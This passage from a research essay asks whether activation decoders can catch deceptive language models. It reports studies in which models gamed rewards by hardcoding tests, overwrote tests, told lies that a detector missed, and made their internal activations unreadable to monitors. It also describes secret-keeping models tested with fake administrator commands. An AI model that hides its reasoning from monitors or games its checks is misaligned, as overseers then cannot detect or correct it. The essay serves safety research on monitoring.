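Christiano and colleagues described an older form of the problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor within the system forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video doesn't show the tampering, but the predictor must in some sense represent it to predict the video correctly.

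The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training data covers only situations people understand, because people must supply the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on this data. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

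An activation oracle is a reporter in this sense, and text inversion is close to human simulation. Bauer and colleagues note that text inversion can match the score of a hypothetical true oracle. NLAs are less exposed to this problem because nobody has to judge their descriptions during reconstruction training, but they do start out imitating summaries of the text.

Planted secrets help here because the tester knows something that the text doesn't contain. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar improvement, in which a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the data, so that a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would lose points. They found that another bad reporter could still pass by searching thoroughly for every trick a person could have devised, though it would miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to people. Similarly, a decoder might learn to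 recognise secrets only in the form that planting gives them, and a perfect score on planted secrets would not rule this out.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and a system can learn to predict them, every optimal system will learn to give the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce one that gives the evaluator's answer.

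The theorem shows only that the bad outcome may occur and gives no probability for it. It also does not rule out methods that favour honest systems on other grounds. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools as one topic for future work. Decoders could provide such feedback, but training them raises the same question of how they generalise.

### Using an instrument beyond its calibration

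A detector might work on states it was never tested on. People trust a kitchen scale checked with brass weights to weigh flour, and many machine learning methods work well outside their training data. Smith and colleagues accept this and don't claim that detectors will fail on strategic deception. They argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, and that an expensive step such as pausing a deployment requires evidence that it does.

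A scale tested on other materials also works on flour because the relation between weight and reading doesn't depend on the material. We have no comparable theory for decoders, and their scores vary even among models that weren't shaped to escape monitoring. In PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 percent of the invented facts, about two and a half times the rate for the open models. The gap may come from how Claude stored the facts or from differences in how they trained the oracles.

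Models also differ from flour in that measurement may shape their internal states. In the vault example, if tampering can fool the reporter, the system has a reason to tamper again. Developers could also produce this effect without training against a decoder, even if no model tries to hide. Suppose half of the hiding models are unreadable, as in the third row of the table, and developers discard every model that the decoder flags. About 50 of the 100 hiding models survive, and 95 percent of those are unreadable. An independent second reading by the same decoder would flag fewer than one in ten of these survivors.

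The objection is stronger when a decoder had no role in training or selecting the model under audit. Smith and colleagues warn that a deceptive model aware of its situation might try to subvert efforts to measure and correct its behaviour, but such a model might be unable to disguise its activations. If it can't, a score on planted states is reasonable evidence of how the decoder will perform on that model, though not a guarantee.

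## Evidence that readers can miss states that still drive behaviour

A decoder's good test score would be stronger evidence if each behaviour always came with an internal state that the decoder recognises. One clear exception is enough to show that this isn't always the case. Researchers have found many exceptions for probes and other simple monitors, but there is little evidence for decoders beyond two small, informal tests.

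### What counts as an obfuscated activation

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, asked whether a model could behave harmfully while its activations looked harmless. Activations are obfuscated if a monitor for some concept gives them a low score, meaning that it detects little of the concept, even though the concept is clearly present.

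Bailey and colleagues defined "low" by a threshold that at most 1 percent of harmless samples exceed, and they measured recall at that threshold.

An activation is obfuscated only relative to a particular monitor, so one monitor may miss what another finds easily. An activation that fools a monitor by accident also counts as obfuscated. A decoder returns sentences rather than a single score, so the nearest equivalent to a misleading score is a description that omits the content or a wrong answer to a question about it.

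The definition also requires evidence, independent of the monitor, that the concept is present. Bailey and colleagues could get this evidence from the model's output, because a model that has written dangerous instructions has behaved harmfully regardless of the monitor's score. An auditor looking for deception seldom has such visible evidence.

### What simple monitors missed

Bailey and colleagues found that the recall of harmfulness probes could fall from 100 percent to 0 while the model still produced the harmful behaviour about 90 percent of the time. On ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), the better probes still caught over 90 percent of cases for the median type, although their training data contained no jailbreaks.

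The probes' success on ordinary jailbreaks, including attacks that were new to them, did not show how they would perform once the activations were also optimized to evade them. Ordinary jailbreaks only have to change what the model writes, much as Taboo training only changes which words a model outputs. A researcher who had tested the probes only on ordinary jailbreaks would therefore have had good grounds for calling them reliable, without learning whether they could withstand attacks on the activations.

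A monitor retrained on all earlier obfuscated activations recognised every one of them, but still missed new ones after more than 70 rounds. Bailey and colleagues can't rule out that the monitor would eventually have caught every obfuscated activation, but they saw no clear sign of progress. Including some obfuscated states in a testbed would therefore improve it, but a decoder that scored perfectly could still miss others.

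Detectors also did worse on complex backdoors than on simple ones. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A simple trigger might be a fixed phrase, and a complex one a more abstract feature of the text. The detectors' recall depended on the kind of planted behaviour even though nobody had trained these models against a detector. The models also carried out the complex backdoors less reliably, so some missed cases may have had a weaker internal signal.

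Researchers sometimes use backdoored models as stand-ins for scheming AI systems, which would pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Bailey and colleagues find it hard to predict how similar the two kinds of model would be in their activations, but they caution against assuming that scheming will be as easy to detect as very simple backdoors. The same caution applies to decoder tests that plant a single secret word, since that is about as simple as planted content can be.

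McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that models can learn to evade monitors they never encountered in training, including deception monitors that researchers later fitted to the same model's ordinary activations. Fitting and testing a reader on the model under audit is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the reader may be accurate on that model's ordinary states and still fail on the states it forms when evading monitoring.

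### What evasion costs

Evading the monitors made a model worse at writing correct SQL database queries. Almost all of its answers still contained SQL, but fewer of the queries were correct, and accuracy fell further as the monitors covered more layers. Apparently, a model can produce something that looks like SQL from many different internal states, but can work out the right query from fewer.

Bailey and colleagues also found that the model's output became mostly incoherent when its activations differed from the originals about as much as those of an unrelated text. This limit is tentative, since a better search might have found equally different activations that kept the output coherent.

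The 2024 paper called its findings a fundamental challenge to latent-space defences. The version that Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, is more measured. It describes the results as "nuanced", calls the loss of performance an "obfuscation tax" and notes some kinds of probe are more robust than others.

If models generally perform worse when they hide their states from a reader, that would help auditors. The deception auditors fear most is difficult, because a model would have to plan over a long period and keep track of what its overseers know. A model that hid this work from a reader might do it less well.

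McGuinness and colleagues, however, report only a modest effect on standard benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, because the SQL test measured the task the model was hiding, while the benchmarks mostly measured other abilities, such as general knowledge and school mathematics. Neither group measured how much performance a model loses when it hides a difficult deception. A model that only had to conceal one fact or give one false answer might lose very little.

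### Two small tests with decoders

Decoders could be harder to evade than probes, because a linear probe depends on one direction in the activation while a decoder can use the whole vector. McGuinness and colleagues found that more complex probes and combinations of probes were harder to evade than a single linear probe, although their recall also fell. But Bailey and colleagues found that activations that evaded one kind of monitor often evaded other kinds, so states that evade probes might also evade decoders.

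In one informal test in 2026, activation oracles became less accurate on models that had learned to evade probes. They lost less accuracy than the probes did on a 9-billion-parameter model but more on a 27-billion-parameter one. In the other, reported by yogesh in *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?*, an NLA recovered the secret word much less often from some altered Taboo models, which also played the game worse.

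This evidence is very weak. The oracle test used only a few sentences per concept, and for some concepts the oracles raised false alarms more than a quarter of the time. The two models also came from different generations, so the contrast between them may not be due to size. The NLA test covered four secret words, one base model and one layer. A description counted as a success only if it contained the exact word, so a good paraphrase would have counted as a miss. The tests give some reason to suspect that decoders can be evaded, but they can't show how large the effect is.

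### Three explanations of a failed reading

Suppose a decoder finds a planted word in one model but not in a second. The word may be gone from the second model, so the decoder is right. It may be present but too weak for the decoder to detect. Or it may be present at full strength in a form the decoder can't read. Only this last case would clearly show that the decoder can miss a state that still drives behaviour.

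The second model's hints help to narrow this down. If they are no longer useful, the model may have partly forgotten the word or the game. If they are as good as before, the word must still influence its computation somewhere, though perhaps at a layer or token that the decoder wasn't given.

In the NLA test, the altered models that kept most of their behaviour scored about 75 percent at the game, compared with 88 to 100 percent for the ordinary Taboo models. The NLA had found the easiest word about 60 percent of the time in an ordinary model. If readability had fallen in proportion to behaviour, this rate would have dropped to between 45 and 51 percent. The actual drops were often much larger, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. But the two need not fall in proportion. A modest weakening could make the word too faint for the NLA to read while leaving it strong enough for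 the model to give decent hints. The test also covered only one layer, so the word might have remained readable at another.

Further measurements can distinguish content that is weak in the activations from content that the decoder fails to read. If an oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" still rank true cases above false ones, as they did for sycophancy, the signal is present and a different threshold would recover part of it. Researchers can also fit a new probe to labelled activations from the second model. If the probe finds the word, the activations contained usable information that the decoder missed. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may also be unable to read the new form.

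The harmfulness results are similarly ambiguous. A model might write dangerous instructions without representing them as dangerous, just as a person can copy out a recipe without considering whether it is healthy. A harmfulness probe would then give a low score because the judgement it is meant to detect never occurred. A decoder might still do well by describing the subject of the instructions.

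This explanation is less plausible for the SQL results. A model can hardly write SQL without representing in some form that it is doing so, yet the recall of SQL monitors also fell to almost zero while the model kept writing it. These results are therefore better evidence that monitors can miss content that is present, even though writing SQL is harmless.

A reader can also fail because it was never good at the task. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found many oracle answers too vague to be proved wrong, which makes them hard to score. Further training doesn't always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that it can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. A failed reading is therefore informative only if the same decoder usually succeeds on comparable states. A fall in success rate from 60 percent to nearly zero would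 need explaining, but a single miss would not if the oracle finds only 14 percent of planted facts, as in PersonaQA.

### Encoded, but not in a form the reader knows

A model computes its output from its activations, so it is hard to dispute that whatever drives its behaviour is encoded somewhere inside it. Defenders of decoders can argue that a good enough reader will therefore find it, but whether a particular reader does depends on what that reader can do.

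Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to measure this. Let *X* be the activation, *Y* the content and 𝒱 the set of readers available. Each reader *f* assigns probabilities to the possible contents, either after seeing the activation or without seeing it, which the symbol ∅ denotes. The usable information is the amount by which seeing the activation improves the best available predictions:

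$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, 𝒱-information equals ordinary mutual information, which measures everything the activation reveals in principle. With a limited set of readers, 𝒱-information can be close to zero even when the mutual information is high. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's plans. Unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing.

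A much simpler encoding can have the same effect. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the encoded content is whether they match. No choice of weights helps a linear probe predict a match, so the probe gets zero bits of usable information. A reader that multiplies the two numbers is right every time, so it gets one full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information but little that is usable.

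A stronger form of the objection is that the subject model's own later layers must use the content, so the encoding can't be as hard to break as a real cipher. An oracle copied from the subject has versions of the same layers, so it should have a good chance of using the content too. This gives decoders an advantage over linear probes, and it may help explain why oracles trained on an original model also work on fine-tuned versions of it.

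Still, the subject's later layers use the content only to choose the next words, while a decoder has to state it. The decoder learned to do this for the encodings in its training data. Further training may cause a form of representation drift in which both the subject's encoding and the layers that use it change. If so, an oracle copied from the earlier model will lack the updated layers.

The formula also uses the best reader in the set, whereas an auditor has one decoder, which can do no better than that reader and may do much worse. Some language model may well be able to read an unfamiliar state, but researchers would probably need labelled examples to obtain it, and they mostly lack those for deception.

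### Whether training would find such states

Unreadable states can exist without being likely. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an extreme case. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone can insert a backdoor that no efficient detector can recognise, even when given the input that triggers it. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible because people already struggle to understand most trained networks.

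ARC treats the training process as an adversary that inserts the backdoor. An adversary with no restrictions always wins, but any restriction may be unrealistic. ARC assumes that the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning. The experiments have a similar limitation, because Bailey and colleagues deliberately searched for most of their obfuscated activations. McGuinness and colleagues studied whether a model can learn evasion, but left open how it might learn this outside an experiment.

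In the earlier example of 1,000 audited models, the risk after a clean reading depended on what share of the hiding models the decoder could not read. The evidence from simple monitors gives reason to believe that this share can be above zero, but is little help in estimating its size. Ordinary jailbreaks left the activations readable, which suggests that unreadable states are uncommon when nothing selects for them. However, detectors missed more of the complex backdoors without any training against a detector, which is evidence against this. The 70 rounds of retraining suggest that there are many unreadable states to find if something does select for them.

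ARC's undetectable backdoor depends on a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily find the backdoor. Unlike the theoretical detector, real developers can observe the whole training process. ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible even when examining the finished model alone is not enough.

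## How training could produce states that a decoder misreads

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the reward, so whether it would produce unreadable states depends on what the reward includes and on what else shifts as the weights change. The fourth premise names two possible causes. A model may learn to deceive even if nothing in its training reads its activations, or developers may include a monitor's score in the reward. A third possible cause is representation drift, which can occur in ordinary training without deception or a monitor. Drift is the natural baseline for the other two because it can affect any model that has trained further since its decoder was built.

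### Drift with no monitor involved

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two small open models and reused them unchanged after routine updates to the models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). After quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, the probes worked almost as well as before. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning. In about 14 percent it ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

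Some concepts drifted much more than others. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A decoder that reads one planted concept well after fine-tuning may therefore no longer read another well.

The information usually survived. Probes refitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also ran the old and new versions of a model on the same texts and, without using labels, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. The map repaired all 111 cases of a stale probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a more severe version of the same pattern, in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps and a similar map restored them in all nine cases.

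Reinforcement learning also causes drift. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's learned features with a fixed sparse autoencoder. By the end of training, about 28 percent of the active features had been replaced. The fraction of variance the autoencoder left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so its reconstruction score barely reflected the change. An NLA's reconstruction score could be equally uninformative about drift. This change in features doesn't prove that the autoencoder misread anything, since the model may have been computing different things. The largest changes were in the last layers, whereas decoders usually read from the middle of the model or somewhat later.

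Ordinary training doesn't select for drift that defeats a decoder. An auditor can also retrain the decoder on the current model, since neither the text-prediction task for oracles nor reconstruction training for NLAs needs labelled examples of deception. But the old decoder's score on planted states doesn't automatically apply to the retrained one.

### Training with a lie detector in the labels

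*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a detector influences the reward. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They fitted a lie detector to 5 percent of the data and used it to label the rest. Their simulated raters liked convincing lies and gave 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it caught.

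These numbers show what would happen if the detector's misses were random. With recall *r*, a lie would earn on average

$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$$

When recall is above one third, this is less than the 1 point for telling the truth, so lying should have scored clearly worse against a detector with 60 percent recall. But models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85 percent of their answers when recall was below about 70 percent, because training favoured the kinds of lies that the detector missed. The recall that Cundy and Gleave had measured on the lies in their dataset was a poor predictor of recall on the lies these models learned to tell.

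Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **High recall.** Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies.
- **Little exploration.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tries out answers of its own. DPO models lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic levels of recall.
- **A strong tie to the original model.** Training can include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model. With recall near 70 percent, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased this penalty. With a weak penalty, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies.

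The detector always read the original model's activations, even when it scored the trained model's answers, so the experiment shows that the answers changed but not whether the trained model's activations did. The detector could also still partly distinguish lies from truthful answers. One model lied in 93 percent of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms.

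### The Obfuscation Atlas

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) separated changes in a model's answers from changes in its activations. Its models wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing a test they could see, while further tests stayed hidden. A model could earn the reward by hardcoding, which means writing a program that returns the answer the visible test expects without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Earlier studies of evasion had rewarded harmful output directly, whereas these models started hardcoding during training because it earned the reward.

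Taufeeque and colleagues trained the probe in a different setting, where a model gave true or false statements in a chat. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and filled in the reply "Yes", which is a lie after a false statement and true otherwise. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation at that word. They trained one version only on simple facts and another on a mixture of existing deception datasets. Both versions separated honest from hardcoded programs with a high AUC. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty based on the probe's score from the reward for passing the test, and used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

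After training, the group compared the probe's score on the trained model with its score when the original model processed the same answer. This comparison distinguishes four outcomes.

| Outcome | The model's program | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attempts a real solution | No alarm | No alarm |
| Open deception | Hardcoded | Alarm | Alarm |
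| Obfuscated policy | Hardcoded, with text that passes the detector | No alarm | No alarm |
| Obfuscated activations | Hardcoded | No alarm | Alarm |

The last row matters most for decoders, because the same text sets off the probe in the original model but not in the trained one. Taufeeque and colleagues found this outcome under standard reinforcement learning, with no penalty from the probe. They attribute it to representation drift that occurs with or without a penalty. The penalty added the third outcome, in which the model's text changed so that it no longer set off the detector.

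Stronger KL and probe penalties made honest models more common. With a KL weight of 0.1, training with the probes reliably produced honest models, which performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to hardcode. The conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* says that sufficiently strong penalties "reliably" give honest models, but the abstract published by FAR.AI, the group's research organisation, says only that they "can". The weaker claim is a better guide to other environments because the experiments covered one kind of task.

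Taufeeque and colleagues describe the change under standard training as a change of belief. Their probe reads how the model represents its own claim to have been truthful. If a model comes to treat hardcoding as a normal way to do the task, it may no longer represent that claim as a lie. A low score would then accurately reflect the model's belief, but an auditor who asked a decoder only about deception would miss the hardcoding.

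### Why a penalty need not change activations

*The Obfuscation Atlas* argues on theoretical grounds that a penalty in the reward should encourage changes in text but not in activations. The reason lies in how the usual methods of reinforcement learning, called policy-gradient methods, update the weights. Let *y* be an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights θ, and $s_\theta(y)$ the score that a monitor gives to the model's activations on that answer. Training aims to reduce the average score, which can fall in two ways. A simplified form of the equation that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* separates them:

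$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term changes how likely each answer is, making high-scoring answers rarer, while the second changes a given answer's score by altering the activations behind it. A policy-gradient method uses only the first term because it treats the reward as a fixed number for each answer. The update therefore doesn't directly reward the model for producing the same answer with different activations.

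The penalty could favour changed activations indirectly, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. An update that makes one answer more likely will also shift activations. If a shift happens to lower the monitor's score for some bad answers, those answers receive more reward and training makes them more common. The equation doesn't show how strong this effect would be.

Fel and colleagues tested both versions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which it could read a forbidden file containing the target. Without a penalty, the model soon opened the file in every attempt. Every version of the penalty based on internal scores nearly eliminated this behavior, but their effects on the original probe differed. They measured these effects on a fixed set of transcripts, so any difference came from the activations. When training also used the second term, the probe's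 accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. When the score entered only the reward, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

The same contrast appeared with harmful requests. The second term reduced the original probe's AUC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the probe's score served only as a reward, AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.87 in models trained without any penalty for harm. In one long run with the second term, AUC fell to 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A decoder that failed this way would be worse than an uninformative one, since auditors would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

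### Evidence that a penalty can change activations anyway

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found the indirect effect that the theory does not rule out. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could earn a reward by overwriting the tests, and subtracted a penalty whenever a probe raised an alarm. The model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Once hacking was common, its activations also shifted, scoring 0.24 lower on average than the original model's on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty in the reward is enough to cause this shift, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

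They also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training without penalising them. The probe's scores did not drift, although the model still learned to hack by exploiting the probe's existing errors. Reinforcement learning and hacking were therefore not enough to produce drift in this environment, so the penalty is the more likely cause. However, *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports drift without a penalty. The two groups used different models, tasks and kinds of probe, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Activations changed in both experiments, which is evidence against assuming that they stay readable when the reward includes a penalty.

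A model's good behaviour after training didn't guarantee that a probe still worked on it. Wong and colleagues fitted another probe to hacks from three earlier training runs and used it as a penalty in seven new runs. The penalty was highly effective at suppressing hacking, but the probe's scores drifted by 0.32, more than the original probe's. An auditor who saw such a model behave well might wrongly assume that the probe would catch a later lapse.

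A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong one at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. The result fits the calculation for Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. If a decoder later influences training, its test score has the same limitation, because it measures how often the decoder is wrong but not whether its errors follow a pattern.

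### What a new reader can recover

In most of these experiments, the old reader failed on the changed activations even though they still contained the information. In the puzzle experiment, Fel and colleagues fitted a new linear probe and recovered an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. For harmful requests, new probes reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 even after the long run. A more complex probe added only 0.02 to 0.04, so the concept had not moved into a form that only a nonlinear reader could use.

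The size of a shift in activations is a poor measure of how much it impairs monitoring. In one run, the average difference between activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUC was still 0.84. A probe can keep working if enough of the difference remains along the direction it reads. A decoder might similarly tolerate a large change in one part of an activation and fail after a smaller change elsewhere.

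Updating the probe during training can also help the model behave better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for the desired behaviour, and the training acted directly on the activations. Models trained against fixed probes soon satisfied them but still complied with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell when the researchers kept refitting the probes. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. After training, new linear probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as in the original model.

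The training method can also affect whether a probe keeps working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe remained useful after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning. New probes were highly accurate in both cases.

These recoveries are good evidence that this kind of training does not usually destroy the information. They are less reassuring for an auditor looking for strategic deception, because fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which are easier to get for harmful text and forbidden file access. The dishonesty probes were trained on models that researchers had instructed to lie, so their high AUC was also a score on planted states. The recoveries also leave open whether a retrained decoder would recover the information as well as a new probe, since the probe has labels for exactly the concept it must find and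 the decoder does not.

### Deception with no monitor in training

If a model learned to deceive people in training that had no monitor in the reward, the reward would have put pressure only on its text. A convincing lie would earn the same reward whether or not the model's activations were readable, so the two direct sources of pressure in the equation would be absent. Knowing about monitoring might add some pressure, but in *Out of Context Obfuscation*, models that had learned facts about a fictitious monitor evaded a probe only when they had both a concrete strategy and a strong incentive to use it.

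One view is that this kind of deception needs no special encoding. To mislead someone, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the other person believes. It has already learned concepts for both from ordinary text, and if nothing penalises readable activations, reusing those concepts is probably easier than developing new ones. Results on planted lies should then carry over reasonably well.

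The best experimental support comes from the probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. A probe trained on examples as simple as true and false statements in a chat recognised hardcoded programs, a kind of deception nobody had planted. The earlier models that made errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt also provide support, since probes could usually recover the correct answer from them. Neither case involved a long-term plan to mislead, so extending the result to such plans relies on their similarity to these cases.

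The other view is that real deception would arise gradually, during long training on many tasks. Planted models imitate this poorly because they are made by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually clear traces. Longer, broader training might spread a deceptive tendency across many parts of the model, or combine it with useful skills such as tact and persuasion. It would also give representations more time to drift. On this view, a decoder could fail on a deceptive model even if nothing had selected against readability.

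Experiments support some of the steps in this argument. Drift without a monitor is well documented. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, for example, standard training led some hardcoded programs to stop setting off the probe. Behaviour that emerges in training can also differ from the examples used to build a detector. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, models learned to pad biographies with invented facts, and a probe that caught 68 percent of the false claims in its training data caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged. The probe's influence on training may explain part of that gap, so the gap isn't a clean measure of deception without monitor pressure. The step from drift to diffuse, long-term deception remains untested, because researchers don't have a model that deceives in this way and whose hidden content they know.

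The two views are partly compatible. Most evidence for drift comes from readers that stayed fixed while the model changed, and new readers usually detected the concept again. This favours the first view on whether deception would leave readable information somewhere in the activations. The second view is more convincing on whether a decoder validated on lightly altered copies of an earlier model would still read that information correctly after months of further training.

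## An experiment with cooperative and strict secret-keeping models

Researchers usually score a decoder on one kind of planted subject, so the score doesn't show how much the decoder's success depends on how readily the subject talks about its secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers trained two kinds of subject to hide the same words, one more forthcoming than the other. They also trained oracles on these subjects' activations, as an auditor might do to keep a decoder up to date with a changed model.

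### Subjects, oracles and prompts

All the models are versions of Qwen3-8B. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies, called subjects, to each keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative subjects learned from conversations in which the assistant hints at the word without writing it. Strict subjects also learned from examples of refusing direct attempts to extract the word. For each word and each kind of subject, one copy trained only on secret-keeping data and another on an equal mix of that data and ordinary chat.

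"Cooperative" here describes how a subject behaves in conversation. In a wider sense, both the cooperative and the strict subjects make up a cooperative testbed, because nothing in their training penalised readable activations.

When ordered outright to reveal the secret word, for instance by a fake administrator command, strict models refused 90 to 96 percent of the time, while cooperative models trained only on secret-keeping data refused at most 2.3 percent. Both kinds rarely revealed the word.

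The researchers compared three kinds of oracle. They trained the clean-model oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and each of the others on activations from a fine-tuned subject. An oracle of the second type is an own-word oracle when it reads a subject with the same secret word as the subject it was trained on, and an other-word oracle when it reads a subject with a different word. Every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B and used the same training questions, so only the source of the activations differed. An oracle trained on the leaf subject's activations therefore did not inherit that subject's secrecy through its weights.

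The subjects answered five kinds of prompt, with 100 prompts of each kind:

- **Hint.** The user asks for a clue.
- **Demand.** The user tries to make the subject reveal the word.
- **Thinking.** The user asks the subject to think about the word without revealing it.
- **Neutral reply.** The user asks for a hint, but the researchers fix the reply as something like "I understand."
- **Unrelated.** The user asks about something else, such as arithmetic.

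The oracle received a layer-18 activation for each token of the subject's reply and had to name the secret word. The researchers measured how often it wrote the exact word, how often Claude Sonnet judged its answer to be the word or a close associate, the probability it gave the word, and the word's rank among all possible tokens.

### Strict subjects were harder for every oracle

The table shows how often each oracle wrote the exact word, as a percentage averaged over the five words. It covers the subjects trained only on secret-keeping data.

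| Prompt | Subject | Clean-model oracle | Other-word oracles | Own-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Cooperative | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Hint | Strict | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| Thinking | Cooperative | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Thinking | Strict | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Demand | Cooperative | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Demand | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral reply | Cooperative | 68 | 4 | Under 1 |
| Neutral reply | Strict | 2 | 2 | Under 1 |
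| Unrelated | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* presents the figures in the first row as averages over all kinds of prompt, but its detailed results show that they apply only to hints. The averages for cooperative subjects over the four kinds of prompt that concern the secret are 80, 44 and 18 percent.

Adding ordinary chat to the cooperative subjects' fine-tuning lowered the clean-model oracle's success from 74 to 40 percent on demands and from 82 to 48 percent on thinking prompts. These drops fit the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, but success on neutral replies rose from 68 to 84 percent. The amount of ordinary chat may also help explain why these scores are much higher than the 21 percent Karvonen and colleagues reported for Taboo, since their subjects trained mostly on chat. Their oracle also read the prompt, whereas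 this one read the reply, which could contain a hint.

### Different states or fewer hints

A strict subject's replies contain fewer hints, so an oracle that relies partly on text inversion would do worse on them even if the internal states were the same. Refusals explain only part of the gap. When asked for a hint, the strict subjects in the table refused about 23 percent of the time. If the clean-model oracle had failed on all these refusals and kept its 94 percent success rate on the other replies, it would have found the word about 73 percent of the time, rather than the actual 44 percent. The strict subjects' hints may also have been vaguer, but the researchers did not measure this.

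The neutral replies are a better test because the text was the same for every subject. Across all words and training mixtures, the clean-model oracle found the word 34 to 98 percent of the time in cooperative subjects and 0 to 13 percent in strict ones. A lack of hints in the text can't explain this difference, so the activations must differ.

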